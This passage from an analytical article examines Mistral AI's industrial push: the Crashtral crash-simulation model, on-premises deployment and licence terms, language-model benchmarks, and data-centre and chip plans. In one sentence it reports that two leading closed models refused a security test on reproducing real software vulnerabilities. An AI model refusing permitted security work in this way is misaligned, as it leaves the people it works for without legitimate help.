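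The unadapted model's error of more than 10 cm makes it useless for most crash engineering, where a few centimetres of intrusion into the footwell can decide whether a design is acceptable. Even after fine-tuning, the error is more than twice the 7 mm that Armadillo achieved on the pickup in the single-vehicle tests, although the two pickups may not be equally difficult. General Motors' researchers saw the same pattern in airflow.

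Pretraining still saves simulations. For an unfamiliar truck, Crashtral needed 44 simulations to reach the target accuracy, while a single-vehicle baseline needed 108, according to Faisal (2026), in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds*. At BMW's 30 hours per simulation, the 64 avoided would take 80 days to run one after another. The saving would matter little to a carmaker with a big cluster, because at 3,000 simulations a week, a hundred take less than six hours of normal capacity.

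Timing is a bigger problem than cost, because Crashtral is least accurate at the start of a project, when engineers would most like quick predictions. At that point, the shape of the structure is still undecided and they have few or no simulations of it. They could start with simulations of the previous generation of the car, which would work if the new one keeps a similar front structure. A switch from a combustion engine to a battery would probably require new simulations, because it changes what sits between the front wheels.

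Mistral also fine-tuned Crashtral on meshes ten times finer than those used in pretraining. This brought the relative error down to about 3 percent, with 18 times fewer simulations than training from scratch. This result may be the most useful one for industry, because a carmaker could teach the model most of the physics with coarse simulations and run only a small number of fine ones, which take much more computation. If "ten times finer" means ten times as many nodes, each element is about 3.2 times narrower, and the longest permitted time step shrinks by the same factor. The solver then does about 32 times as much work (10 × 3.2). The average simulation would go from 218 core-hours to roughly 6,900, which is close to what BMW needs for a complex simulation.

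### CarCrashNet, GeoTransolver and Shift-Crash

Crashtral looks far better in the published figures than three closely related models from 2026, mostly because of the data.

| Work | Simulations | Vehicles | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashtral | 55,049 | 10 | 56.3 km/h |
| CarCrashNet, full vehicles | 825 | 3 | 50 to 64 km/h |
| GeoTransolver, car crash test | 150 | 1, bare body only | 56 km/h |
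| Shift-Crash | 5,000 | 1 | 56 km/h |

*CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, along with the CrashSolver network. The dataset contains 14,742 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a pole, as well as 500 crashes of a Toyota Yaris, 250 of a Dodge Neon and 75 of a Chevrolet Silverado pickup. The researchers varied the impact speed and made two groups of parts at the front up to 10 percent thicker or thinner. CrashSolver sorts the parts by function into groups such as rails, bumper and cabin floor. It first computes what happens within each group and then passes information between the groups.

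CrashSolver's root-mean-square error was 21.8 mm for the Yaris, 32.8 mm for the Neon and 61.5 mm for the Silverado. The errors of all four networks that the researchers compared were within 1 mm of each other on the Yaris, but on the Silverado the next-best network had an error of 79.2 mm.

Much of the roughly ninefold gap between CrashSolver's 61.5 mm and Armadillo's 7.11 mm disappears when the networks learn from the same crashes. CrashSolver had only 56 Silverado crashes to learn from and had to handle different speeds. A vehicle at 64 km/h has 64 percent more kinetic energy than the same vehicle at 50 km/h. Mistral's comparison on its own data is fairer than comparing the published figures, and there the strongest competitor was within 1.5 mm of Armadillo at every size.

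GeoTransolver is a version of Transolver that gives the network more information about the local shape around each point. Akhare and colleagues tested it on 150 variants of a bare car body, the same kind of data that Nabian and colleagues used. The best version, which uses a form of attention called FLARE that needs less computation, had a relative error of 0.9 percent in position, compared with 1.6 percent for Transolver.

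They also measured acceleration in the footwells, where the earlier work was weakest. The mean squared error on the driver's side fell from 2,140 for Transolver to 1,270 for the best version. If these figures are in metres and seconds, the typical error is still about 36 m/s², or 3.6 g. This isn't comparable with Crashtral's 0.56 g, because the OLC averages over much of the crash, while footwell acceleration changes from one millisecond to the next. Akhare and colleagues name transfer to new vehicles as a goal for future research, and Mistral has now tried it.

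The American company Luminary launched Shift-Crash at an engineering congress in Detroit in April 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Luminary Unveils SHIFT-Crash* (2026). The model was trained on 5,000 crashes of a 2010 Toyota Yaris and predicts deformation and stress in seconds, while a conventional simulation takes 10 to 12 hours. DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction* repeats the company's statement that the model carries over what it learns from one vehicle programme to the next. Training on a single car gives little reason to expect this, and Crashtral's 106 mm error after training on eight vehicles suggests that Shift-Crash would need substantial retraining for another car.

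Luminary has put its data on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Luminary Cloud's *SHIFT-Crash* (2026) recommends it for comparing crash networks. Researchers could run Crashtral on it after January, but Luminary changed the shape of a Yaris model that CCSA developed, and Mistral took some of its vehicles from CCSA. If the Yaris is among Crashtral's eight training vehicles, a low error on Luminary's crashes would show that the model can handle new versions of a familiar car, but not whether it can handle unfamiliar cars.

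### Other crashes, real crashes and production cars

Crashtral has been trained on only one kind of crash. Its training data does not include frontal crashes that hit just one corner of the car. It also lacks side and rear impacts, which Faisal reports Mistral plans to add in future versions.

The fixed speed is easier to overlook because Crashtral accepts impact speed as an input. Every crash in its training data happened at 56.3 km/h, so the network could not learn the effect of a different speed. A user could enter 64 km/h and get a plausible picture of a crash with 29 percent more energy. The picture might be roughly right, but no published test supports it. The CarCrashNet simulations would be useful here, since they cover this range of speeds.

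Mistral measured all these errors against a solver's simulations, which have errors of their own that a network would reproduce if it copied them perfectly. Elrefaie and colleagues checked OpenRadioss, which Mistral also used, against a commercial solver and a physical crash test. Their detailed baseline model differed from the commercial solver by 7.2 percent in peak force on the wall. Compared with the physical test, it overestimated the peak force by about 14.6 percent and underestimated how long the force lasted by about 19.6 percent.

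An error that is the same for every design would not change their ranking, but engineers would need to compare Crashtral's predictions with real crashes before using it to check a design against a legal limit. Measurements are available from the physical tests that CCSA (2022) used to validate its Dodge Ram model. These include an NHTSA crash into a full-width wall at 56.3 km/h, the same conditions as in Crashtral's training data. The virtual truck has measuring points at the rear seats and on top of the engine, so researchers could compare the predicted and recorded motion there.

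The outputs that Razzaq lists also leave out tearing. They include displacement, stress and strain, but not whether an element has failed. An engineer can see from high plastic strain that a part may tear, but not how the rest of the structure behaves afterward. O'Shei also doubts whether the accuracy will hold for unusual crumple zones and new composite materials, which tend to splinter where steel would fold.

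Stellantis, which makes Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat cars, is evaluating Crashtral against its own crash data. This could reveal much more than another test on public vehicle models, because Stellantis knows how its finished cars performed and has production meshes that Mistral has never seen. Stellantis had published no results by early December. Tata Motors is exploring a collaboration, and Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company in the same Indian group, is studying whether the model would be useful in crash engineering. Faisal says Crashtral is not yet a production tool and can't replace conventional simulation or physical crash tests.

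### Could cars take two years to develop instead of three?

Johannes Brandstetter, who leads AI for engineering at Mistral, told Dotson that with the technology, "you could bring down car development from three years to two years." His reasoning is that carmakers spend roughly 30 percent of the time between the first design and production on crash simulations.

Thirty percent of 36 months is 10.8 months, so even removing crash simulation entirely would save less than the promised year. Crashtral would not remove all of it, because engineers would still have to run some simulations for fine-tuning and then check the best designs with the solver. Cutting two thirds of the simulation time would save about seven months.

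Even the seven-month figure holds only if everybody else is waiting for the crash team. Other engineers are working on the suspension, the software and the factory tools at the same time, so a faster crash simulation brings the launch forward only where it was holding them up. It also doesn't shorten the physical tests. Elrefaie and colleagues cite a 2010 Toyota statement that each crash test took 11 working days to plan and carry out.

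A serious crash problem discovered after the company has ordered its production tools can delay a car by months, and engineers who have tried a thousand designs are less likely to run into one than engineers who have tried fifty. This would be Brandstetter's best argument, but his 30 percent figure doesn't account for it. Neil Ashton, Mistral's head of computational engineering, made a more modest claim, telling Dotson that engineers could use the model to narrow down which designs to pursue and so run fewer long simulations. The published results support that claim for frontal crashes, once Crashtral has been trained on a few dozen simulations of the same car, but taking a whole year off the schedule would be surprising.

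## How Mistral's models are adapted and run under a customer's control

A carmaker that downloads Crashtral in January will get only the model's parameters. Someone will still have to fine-tune the model, install it and connect it to the software that engineers already use. Mistral wants to sell that work too. In *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI*, Patience (2026), an analyst at Futurum, a research firm that also advises technology companies, interpreted the May announcements as an attempt to turn a company that mainly sold models into a "full-stack" supplier. He doubted whether Mistral could execute the plan as well as it had presented it.

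### What Mistral sells together

The general language models read text and images and write text and code. They range from Ministral 3 3B, with three billion parameters, to Mistral Large 4, with about a trillion. The physics models are the neural surrogates, including Crashtral.

Forge, which Mistral launched in March 2026, is a service for training models on a customer's data. Mistral's *Custom model training* describes options ranging from small LoRA add-ons, which worked well in the General Motors airflow study, to training a new model from scratch. ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency were early users, according to longform.social. Customers pay licence fees and can pay extra for help with data and for Mistral scientists to work alongside their staff, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*.

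Mistral promotes training from scratch as Forge's advantage over rivals, most of which adapt existing models, according to BusinessGhana's *Mistral bets on build your own AI as it takes on OpenAI*. Few manufacturers should want to train from scratch, given the computing it can require. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Large 4 took about two months on 4,000 processors, which is nearly six million processor-hours. Forge customers can start from Mistral's open models instead. Even so, eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* reported that analysts expected few companies to adopt Forge soon, because it requires money, well-organised data and technical staff.

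Vibe, the part most employees would see, has two modes. Work Mode connects to programs such as Outlook, SharePoint and Slack, drafts documents and runs recurring tasks. Code Mode writes software in isolated cloud environments and keeps working after the user switches off their computer. A company that wants everything on its own premises would need to ask which of these cloud features work there.

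### One deployment from start to finish

Suppose a company that makes metal fittings for aircraft wants an assistant that knows its design rules and can run its simulation software.

The company first chooses a base model. Large 4 is the most capable. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), it contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, and sends each fragment of text through only four of them plus one that is always active. It therefore uses about 49 billion parameters at a time. This saves computation but not memory, because the next fragment may need different experts. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill about 1,050 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves little room for the text itself, so the company would have to compress the weights or buy a second server.

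Anyone can download Large 4. Its licence lets the fittings maker modify the model and use it commercially, but a business that offers the model to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. The fittings maker would hold a copy of the weights, Mistral would keep the intellectual property in the original model, and none of the company's data would have left its premises.

Next, the engineers prepare their data. They remove outdated rules and clients' documents, then write example questions with good answers. They also have to separate the material by confidentiality, because anything the model learns in training may come out in an answer to any user, whereas a search system can check whether a person has permission to open a file. It would be sensible to train the model on general design rules and software commands, and keep confidential projects in a searchable archive.

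If this work happens on the company's own computers, the data stays there, but if it happens on Mistral's, the standard contract affects how Mistral can use the data. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that gives Mistral perpetual, irrevocable permission to train its own models on some customer data, including data that a moderation system flags and anything a customer enters into an experimental "Labs" model. ConductAtlas also records a change that extended the limit on Mistral's liability to claims for breach of confidentiality. Airbus and BMW have probably negotiated stricter terms, but neither has published them. The terms matter to both companies because Mistral wants industrial data for its own research.

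The company then fine-tunes the model. It might train a LoRA on its worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and the training program rewards successful attempts, such as a simulation script that runs without errors. VentureBeat describes Mistral doing something similar for a hedge fund, where it helped write custom tests and then trained a model to do better on them.

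Ownership of an adapted model is less clear than Mistral's marketing suggests. The company says customers can keep ownership of both their models and their data. Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms*, which cover models that customers use through another company, reserve modifications of Mistral's products for Mistral but exclude "any developments made by you to customize a Mistral AI Product". If the fittings maker's own staff tuned a model, it would seem to belong to the fittings maker. If Mistral's visiting engineers did the tuning, "made by you" would describe it poorly. BMW and Mistral are training their crash model together and have not said publicly who will own it or whether BMW could take the weights to another supplier.

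The company then evaluates the model on questions it kept out of training. Mistral's *Build AI models that know your enterprise* promises tests built around the customer's own measures of success instead of generic benchmarks. These tests need to be large, because on 200 questions a rise from 80 to 85 percent is only ten more correct answers, which could be luck. The engineers should also repeat some general tests, because training on a narrow task can make a model worse at others, and Maier points out that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. The company should make sure it owns the questions so it can later use them to compare Mistral with a competitor.

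Mistral's *Self-Deployment* recommends running the models with vLLM, a program that loads the weights and answers requests from other software. Customers who also want tools to manage users and teams can ask for a self-hosted version of Mistral's AI Studio. Mistral's assistant, Vibe, can be deployed in three ways, according to *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS, or can I deploy it*, which uses its old name, le Chat. Customers can share Mistral's servers, have a private section of a cloud that Mistral manages, or run everything themselves. Only the last option gives the customer control of both the weights and the data. With a trusted cloud such as Scaleway, which Airbus uses, a third company also has physical control of the machines.

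Then the model needs access to the engineers' tools. A common method is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a language model to call other programs. Mistral's *Additional Terms* make the customer responsible for having the right to connect each tool, and give Mistral permission to send the customer's inputs to it. If the fittings maker connected its on-premises model to a simulation service in somebody else's cloud, the model would send the shape of each part outside the company, which could undo much of the benefit of keeping the model on-premises. Mistral assigns to commercial customers whatever rights it holds in the model's answers, but the value of those rights depends on how national law treats AI-generated material.

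Once engineers are using the assistant, the company has to monitor it and decide when to update it. A LoRA works only with the base model it was trained on, so moving to a new Mistral model means repeating the fine-tuning and the tests. Under its terms for products on customers' own infrastructure, Mistral can use anonymised or aggregated usage data, including performance measurements and user feedback, to improve its products, and this data is Mistral's "sole property". An engineer who explains in a feedback form why the assistant made a mistake about a secret part may be giving Mistral more information than the company intended.

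### Updating a model with no outside connection

Military customers often go further than on-premises installation and use an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside at all. Nothing can update itself, so people have to carry the files in. GitLab, a company that makes software for programmers, publishes instructions for installing its own coding agent this way. Staff download the model weights and several containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run) on a connected computer, then transfer them by hand. A careful update of a Mistral model would go roughly like this:

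1. Staff download the new files on a connected computer and check their digital signatures, to make sure nobody has altered them.
2. They scan the files for malicious software and copy them to an approved drive. Some sites use a data diode instead, a device that lets data flow in only one direction.
3. Inside the secure network, they install the model on a test server and run the company's own evaluation again.
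4. If the results are good, they switch users to the new version and keep the old one in case of problems.

Copying Mistral Large 4's 1,050 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take less than two and a half hours, but security approval and testing could take weeks.

Customers that run the model on an isolated system wait longer for updates and repairs. In October, three weeks of extra training raised Large 4's score on a programming test from 28 to 41 percent, according to Mistral. An isolated site that updates twice a year could wait six months for a similar improvement, or for a fix to a security hole in vLLM. It also can't use web search or rent extra computers during a busy week. If the model starts giving strange answers, Mistral's engineers can't inspect the system remotely, so somebody with a security clearance has to visit.

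Usage data also stays inside the installation unless someone carries it out, so Mistral and the customer need another way to handle licences and billing. Airbus has not said whether its secure installations will be air-gapped or only closed to the public internet.

### How a language model could help to lighten a bracket

Mistral AI wants engineers to "define the intent and verify outcomes" while its software does the work in between. A language model would operate the engineering tools, and a neural surrogate would predict how each design behaves, so the language model would not need to calculate stresses itself.

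In an invented example, a flat aluminium bracket sticks out 100 mm from a wall and carries 1,000 newtons at its tip. It is 40 mm wide and 10 mm thick. An engineer asks the assistant to make it as light as possible while keeping the stress below 200 megapascals (MPa) and the movement of the tip below 2 mm. The language model turns this request into a list of dimensions it may change and limits it must respect. It then writes the commands that produce each new shape, sends the shape to the surrogate and reads the result.

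A bracket this simple doesn't need a surrogate. For a straight arm, the highest stress is 6FL/(bt²) and the tip moves by 4FL³/(Ebt³), where F is the load, L the length, b the width, t the thickness and E the stiffness of aluminium, about 70,000 MPa. A real bracket has holes, rounded corners and several loads, so an engineer would need a simulation or a surrogate to fill in the same columns.

| Design | Mass | Highest stress | Tip movement | Result |
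|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 10 mm thick | 108 g | 150 MPa | 1.43 mm | Starting point |
| Straight, 9 mm | 97 g | 185 MPa | 1.96 mm | Passes |
| Straight, 8.5 mm | 92 g | 208 MPa | 2.33 mm | Fails both limits |
| Tapered, 9 mm | 73 g | 185 MPa | 2.27 mm | Bends too far |
| Tapered, 9.5 mm | 77 g | 166 MPa | 1.93 mm | Passes |

Making the arm thinner saves about 10 percent of the weight before it fails. Because bending is strongest at the wall, the language model might then suggest narrowing the arm from 40 mm there to 20 mm at the tip. The first tapered version bends too far, so the model adds half a millimetre of thickness. The resulting bracket is 29 percent lighter than the original. The model sends this design to the conventional solver, and the engineer reviews the result.

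An ordinary optimisation program would find the best thickness more reliably than a language model, and with less computation. The language model is more useful for proposing the taper, preparing files for several incompatible programs and diagnosing failed simulations.

The model can also make mistakes that are easy to miss. If it leaves out one of the loads, every design will look better than it is. The engineer should therefore store the loads and limits where the model can't change them.

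The surrogate's errors can also make failing designs appear to pass. Suppose the loop tries 1,000 designs that would all bend by 2.1 mm, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. About 23 of the designs will appear to pass. A program that searches for the lightest passing design tends to select such designs, so the final check with the solver matters more after a large automated search than after an engineer has tried three designs by hand.

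### How Mistral's language models compare

A design loop depends on a language model that can use software competently for long periods, and Mistral's models are well behind at this. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into one index. The table gives index scores from 27 October for other developers' models and from late November, after a minor revision of the index, for Mistral's.

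| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Open | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Open | 26 |
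| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral, France | Open | 5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, so the gap between Large 4 and the best models has probably grown. Large 4 also scores ten points below Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported an earlier score of 38 for the preview, but that score came from an older version of the index and isn't comparable.

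Large 4 isn't cheap enough to make up for this. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* puts its cost at $2.06 per task in the index, compared with $1.27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) also named the cost of inference as the model's biggest flaw. A company that runs Large 4 on its own servers would have different costs, but it would still pay for any extra text the model generates before reaching an answer.

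Large 4 is strongest at programming. When Mistral released the weights at the end of October, it called Large 4 the best open model for coding, but the evidence was thin. On FrontierCode, a set of 132 programming tasks, Large 4 scored 19.7 percent and DeepSeek's model 19.3, a difference of about half a task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 41 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 40. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 67 percent on the same test when Artificial Analysis ran it, and Moonshot released the model's weights about a week after Mistral's announcement, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026). The testers may have set up the two runs differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap.

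Mensch told French radio on 8 October that Mistral was only "a few months" from catching up with the American giants. He cited a "technological leap" with Large 4 and far more computing power for training, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He also promised that Mistral's models would get much better at mathematics in the coming months. In May, however, Patience had called general-purpose AI a race that Mistral was unlikely to lead.

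Mensch may be right about single skills, since Large 4 improved by 13 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in three weeks. But its overall score rose only from 25 in the preview to 26 in the finished version, so the extra training improved its other abilities much less. It would need another 32 points to match even the October leaders, which are also improving, so it looks very unlikely to catch up overall within a few months.

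For some engineering work, this matters little. The surrogates are separate models, so a better Large 4 would not improve Crashtral's predictions. A model that drafts maintenance instructions needs to follow the company's records accurately, and fine-tuning and database checks can help a weaker model do that. In security work, the strongest closed models can be the wrong choice. Large 4 scored 82 percent on a test that involved reproducing real software vulnerabilities. Maier notes that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

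The gap matters much more for an agent that runs a long series of tools. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, the whole series succeeds about nine times in ten. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds only two times in three. None of the nine tests covers mechanical design, but Terminal-Bench-Science comes close, because it requires agents to do scientific research with command-line tools. GPT-6 Astra completed 63 percent of its tasks, while most open models completed fewer than 10 percent. Fine-tuning can teach a model the commands of a particular solver, but it is less likely to teach it how to handle solver failures that weren't in the training data.

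Manufacturers that want a more capable model on their own premises could also use the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about three eight-processor servers, while Large 4 nearly fills one. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Mistral markets Large 4 as the best open model built in the West, so its appeal depends partly on customers who won't use a Chinese one. Mistral's own platform includes a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. A company that keeps its training examples, test questions and tool connections can replace the language model later without changing its surrogates.

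## Data centres, chips and dependence on Nvidia

Chips are much harder to replace than language models, for both manufacturers and Mistral. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, supplies the hardware in Mistral's data centres and some of the software behind its engineering products. Mensch thinks Mistral should have its own chips one day, but the company has not announced a project to design them.

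### Les Ulis and the other sites

At the May summit Mistral announced a 10-megawatt (MW) data centre at Les Ulis, south of Paris, for inference only. Mistral AI said the site would give it direct control over its computing capacity. It controls the servers but rents the space from Digital Realty, an American data centre company listed in New York. Digital Realty (2026) announced the same day that it would host the machines on its Paris South campus, which Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026) places in Les Ulis.

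Mistral planned to open the site in the third quarter of 2026. By early December, neither company had publicly confirmed that the site was running. In September, the timeline on Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud* still ended in March and did not mention Les Ulis. The site may not be delayed, since RTÉ reported a looser opening date of the second half of 2026.

Most of Mistral's capacity is elsewhere.

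| Site | Power | Main use | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris | 40 to 44 MW | Training, with some inference | Running |
| Les Ulis, near Paris | 10 MW | Inference | Opening not confirmed |
| Sweden | 23 MW | Training and inference | Due in 2027 |

Mistral borrowed money to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 processors, the main equipment at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Linklaters, a law firm that advised the lenders, put Mistral's total powered capacity at 44 MW once the processors were installed. W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) gives 40 MW for the site. The Swedish site will cost €1.2 billion, according to the Financial Times' *Mistral raises $830mn to build Nvidia-powered AI centres in Europe*.

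Together the three sites come to at most 77 MW. Mistral wants 200 MW by the end of 2027 and one gigawatt (1,000 MW) by 2030. Mensch gave French members of parliament an earlier date for the gigawatt, 2029, according to Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. He also told them that a gigawatt of AI capacity takes about $50 billion of investment over five years. At that rate, the €4 billion programme that Mistral described in May would pay for about 90 MW. If Mistral also spent all of the €3 billion it raised in September on data centres, the total would be only about 160 MW.

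Mistral has therefore started selling capacity before building it. In August, Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) introduced "European Compute Units", which turn a customer's commitment into access to future data centres. According to Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026), customers sign up for around five years and can't leave early. The first five are ASML, CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini and the French state institution Caisse des Dépôts. The gigawatt in Stanciuc's headline is the upper limit of Mistral's plan rather than the amount these customers bought, and Mistral says the commitments will help determine what it builds. Stanciuc also notes that an order from an investor such as ASML is weaker evidence of demand on the open market than an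 order from an outsider.

Microsoft may be the most surprising customer. In July it agreed to use part of the capacity Mistral is developing in Europe, in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

Neither Airbus nor BMW is among the first five. Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres and clouds, and Airbus's most secret work can't go to Les Ulis. The site will probably matter more for office assistants and coding agents than for the industrial deals.

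### How many processors 10 megawatts can power

Neither Mistral nor Digital Realty has announced how many processors Les Ulis will hold. The number depends on how much power each one needs, including its share of networking, storage and cooling. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 that draw roughly 135 kilowatts (kW), or 1.9 kW per processor. The second and third estimates below add 15 percent for networking and storage, and the second adds another 25 percent for cooling.

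| Assumption | Power per processor | Processors in 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Same ratio as 13,800 processors in 44 MW | 3.2 kW | 3,100 |
| Rack figures, with the 10 MW covering cooling | 2.7 kW | 3,700 |
| Rack figures, with cooling on top of the 10 MW | 2.2 kW | 4,600 |

The first estimate is probably too low. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* treats the 44 MW as the capacity of the 13,800 GPUs alone, but Linklaters describes it as Mistral's total, which could include the older Nvidia machines the company was already running.

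An estimated 3,100 to 4,600 processors is about as many as the 3,800 Mistral used to train Large 4. That capacity is modest for a service to large companies. Mensch told the members of parliament that an AI assistant working continuously for one employee needs roughly 1 kW of processor power, so 10 MW would support about 10,000 assistants. CMA CGM alone wants to give its AI platform to nearly 80,000 people, though few of them would use an assistant all day.

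### What Mensch said about designing chips

Mensch told CNBC on the day of the summit that designing chips was an interesting idea and that Mistral was not ruling it out, according to NDTV's *This AI Startup, Backed By NVIDIA, Plans To Design Its Own Computer*. Digital Today, a Korean outlet, reported that he went further in the same interview, saying that Mistral would eventually make its own chips and should do so. He added that having its own chip could meaningfully cut the cost of delivering tokens, or fragments of text. For now, he said, Mistral relies on Nvidia, which he called a great partner.

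These remarks describe an ambition, which NDTV's headline calls a plan. The article says Mistral is planning to explore the possibility, but neither outlet reports a design team, budget, manufacturing partner or date.

Mistral had announced nothing more definite by early December. Its closest step was a partnership in September with Samsung, which makes memory chips and runs a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Samsung also led Mistral's funding round at the same time (Samsung, 2026). But Samsung is the customer in this partnership, and will use Mistral's models to develop on-premises AI for its own chip operations, according to Evertiq's *Samsung partners with Mistral AI to advance chip infrastructure* (2026). The investment could make it easier for Mistral to get a chip manufactured later, but it isn't evidence that Mistral is designing one.

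### Why an inference chip could be cheaper to run

Nvidia's processors have to suit thousands of customers, who use them for training, inference, scientific calculations and graphics. Mistral knows which models it will run at Les Ulis, so a chip of its own could leave out whatever those models don't need.

The biggest opportunity is in memory. Large 4 uses about 49 billion parameters for each token. At one byte per parameter, the hardware has to fetch 49 gigabytes from memory to produce one token for one user. A GB300 can fetch about 8,000 gigabytes per second, enough for 163 tokens. Each token also takes about 98 billion arithmetic operations, two per parameter. The GB300 can do about 5,000 trillion per second, enough for 51,000 tokens. With a single user, its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99 percent of the time, waiting for data. Large 4 is too big for one GB300, but spreading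 it over several raises both limits equally.

Data centres reduce the waste by serving many users together, so each parameter they fetch is used for several of them. This works less well for Large 4 than for a simpler model, because different users' tokens go to different experts. The hardware also has to fetch a separate record of each user's conversation. A chip designed for this work could have faster memory and fewer arithmetic circuits, and so produce more tokens for the same money and electricity.

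An inference chip would do less for physics AI. Crashtral processes all of a vehicle's patches together, so each time it fetches parameters from memory, it uses many of them thousands of times. Arithmetic is therefore more likely than memory access to limit its speed. The conventional solvers that produce the training data need high-precision arithmetic, which a designer would probably leave out of an inference chip. Mistral would still need other processors for much of its engineering work.

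A custom chip tuned for Large 4 could also lose its advantage soon after it arrived if Mistral's next models worked differently, for example in how they used memory. Mistral could avoid this risk by buying specialised chips instead. In 2025 it used such chips, from the American company Cerebras, to speed up its Le Chat assistant.

### From a design to a working chip

The times and costs below are typical for a large AI chip made with an advanced manufacturing process.

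| Stage | Time | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 to 6 months | Engineers choose the chip's main parts and simulate models running on it |
| Logic design and verification | 12 to 18 months | A large team describes the circuits in code and tests them for errors |
| Physical design | 6 to 9 months, partly overlapping | Software places and connects billions of transistors |
| First manufacture | 3 to 5 months | A foundry prints the circuits, using a set of masks that costs tens of millions of dollars |
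| Packaging and testing | 3 to 6 months | A supplier joins the chip to its memory, and engineers look for faults |

The whole process usually takes two to three years. A serious fault in the first chips can add six months and require another set of masks. Google got its first AI chip into its data centres in 15 months, but that was a simpler chip made with an older manufacturing process. If Mistral had started on the day of Mensch's interview, it could expect finished chips between the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2029. By then it would have had to buy much of the hardware for its gigawatt of capacity from someone else.

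One version of such a chip can cost about $500 million, and the software and surrounding equipment can double that. The number of chips Mistral would need to recover the money is the development cost divided by the saving on each chip. Mistral's $830 million loan works out at about $60,000 for each of the 13,800 Nvidia processors. Suppose its own chip did the same work for $15,000 less. Mistral would then have to install

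500,000,000 / 15,000 ≈ 33,000

of them, or about 67,000 if the full cost reached $1 billion. Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis together will have 17,000 to 18,000 processors. At 3.2 kW each, a gigawatt would power more than 300,000. A custom chip therefore makes little financial sense at Mistral's present size, but it could make sense if Mistral gets anywhere near its 2030 target.

Even if Mistral designed its own chips, it would replace one supplier with several. The main design software comes from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and from a US-based division of Siemens. Companies new to chips often hire Broadcom or Marvell, also American, for much of the physical design. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need in large quantities. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, with Samsung and Intel as the alternatives. All three foundries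 use ASML's machines, but ASML doesn't manufacture chips for customers.

With its own chip, Mistral would gain bargaining power with Nvidia and keep some of the money that now goes to Nvidia as profit. Airbus and other customers with their own servers would benefit only if they also bought the chip, which would tie them more closely to one supplier.

### Nvidia's software and the October agreement

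A new chip would also need software to replace Nvidia's. Since 2007, programmers have been building on CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing programs that run on its processors. They also use a large collection of libraries for common calculations. Code written directly for CUDA must be converted to run on other companies' chips, and it often then needs months of tuning to match its original speed.

Language models are easier to run without Nvidia's processors. The vLLM program that Mistral recommends also works on processors from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, so a customer that has downloaded Large 4 has some choice. Nvidia also sells software that makes its own processors more convenient to use. In 2025 Nvidia said it was working with Mistral on packaged versions of several models, tuned for fast inference. One of them, Mistral Nemotron, was available only with Nvidia's AI Enterprise software platform.

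The two companies extended this relationship to engineering on 21 October 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Advances AI for Engineering with NVIDIA*, the work has several parts:

- Mistral will use Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries and Warp, a tool for writing simulation programs in the Python language, to speed up the generation of training data and its physics models.
- It will connect its models to Omniverse, Nvidia's software for building three-dimensional scenes. An engineer could use this to turn a design into an object that is ready to simulate.
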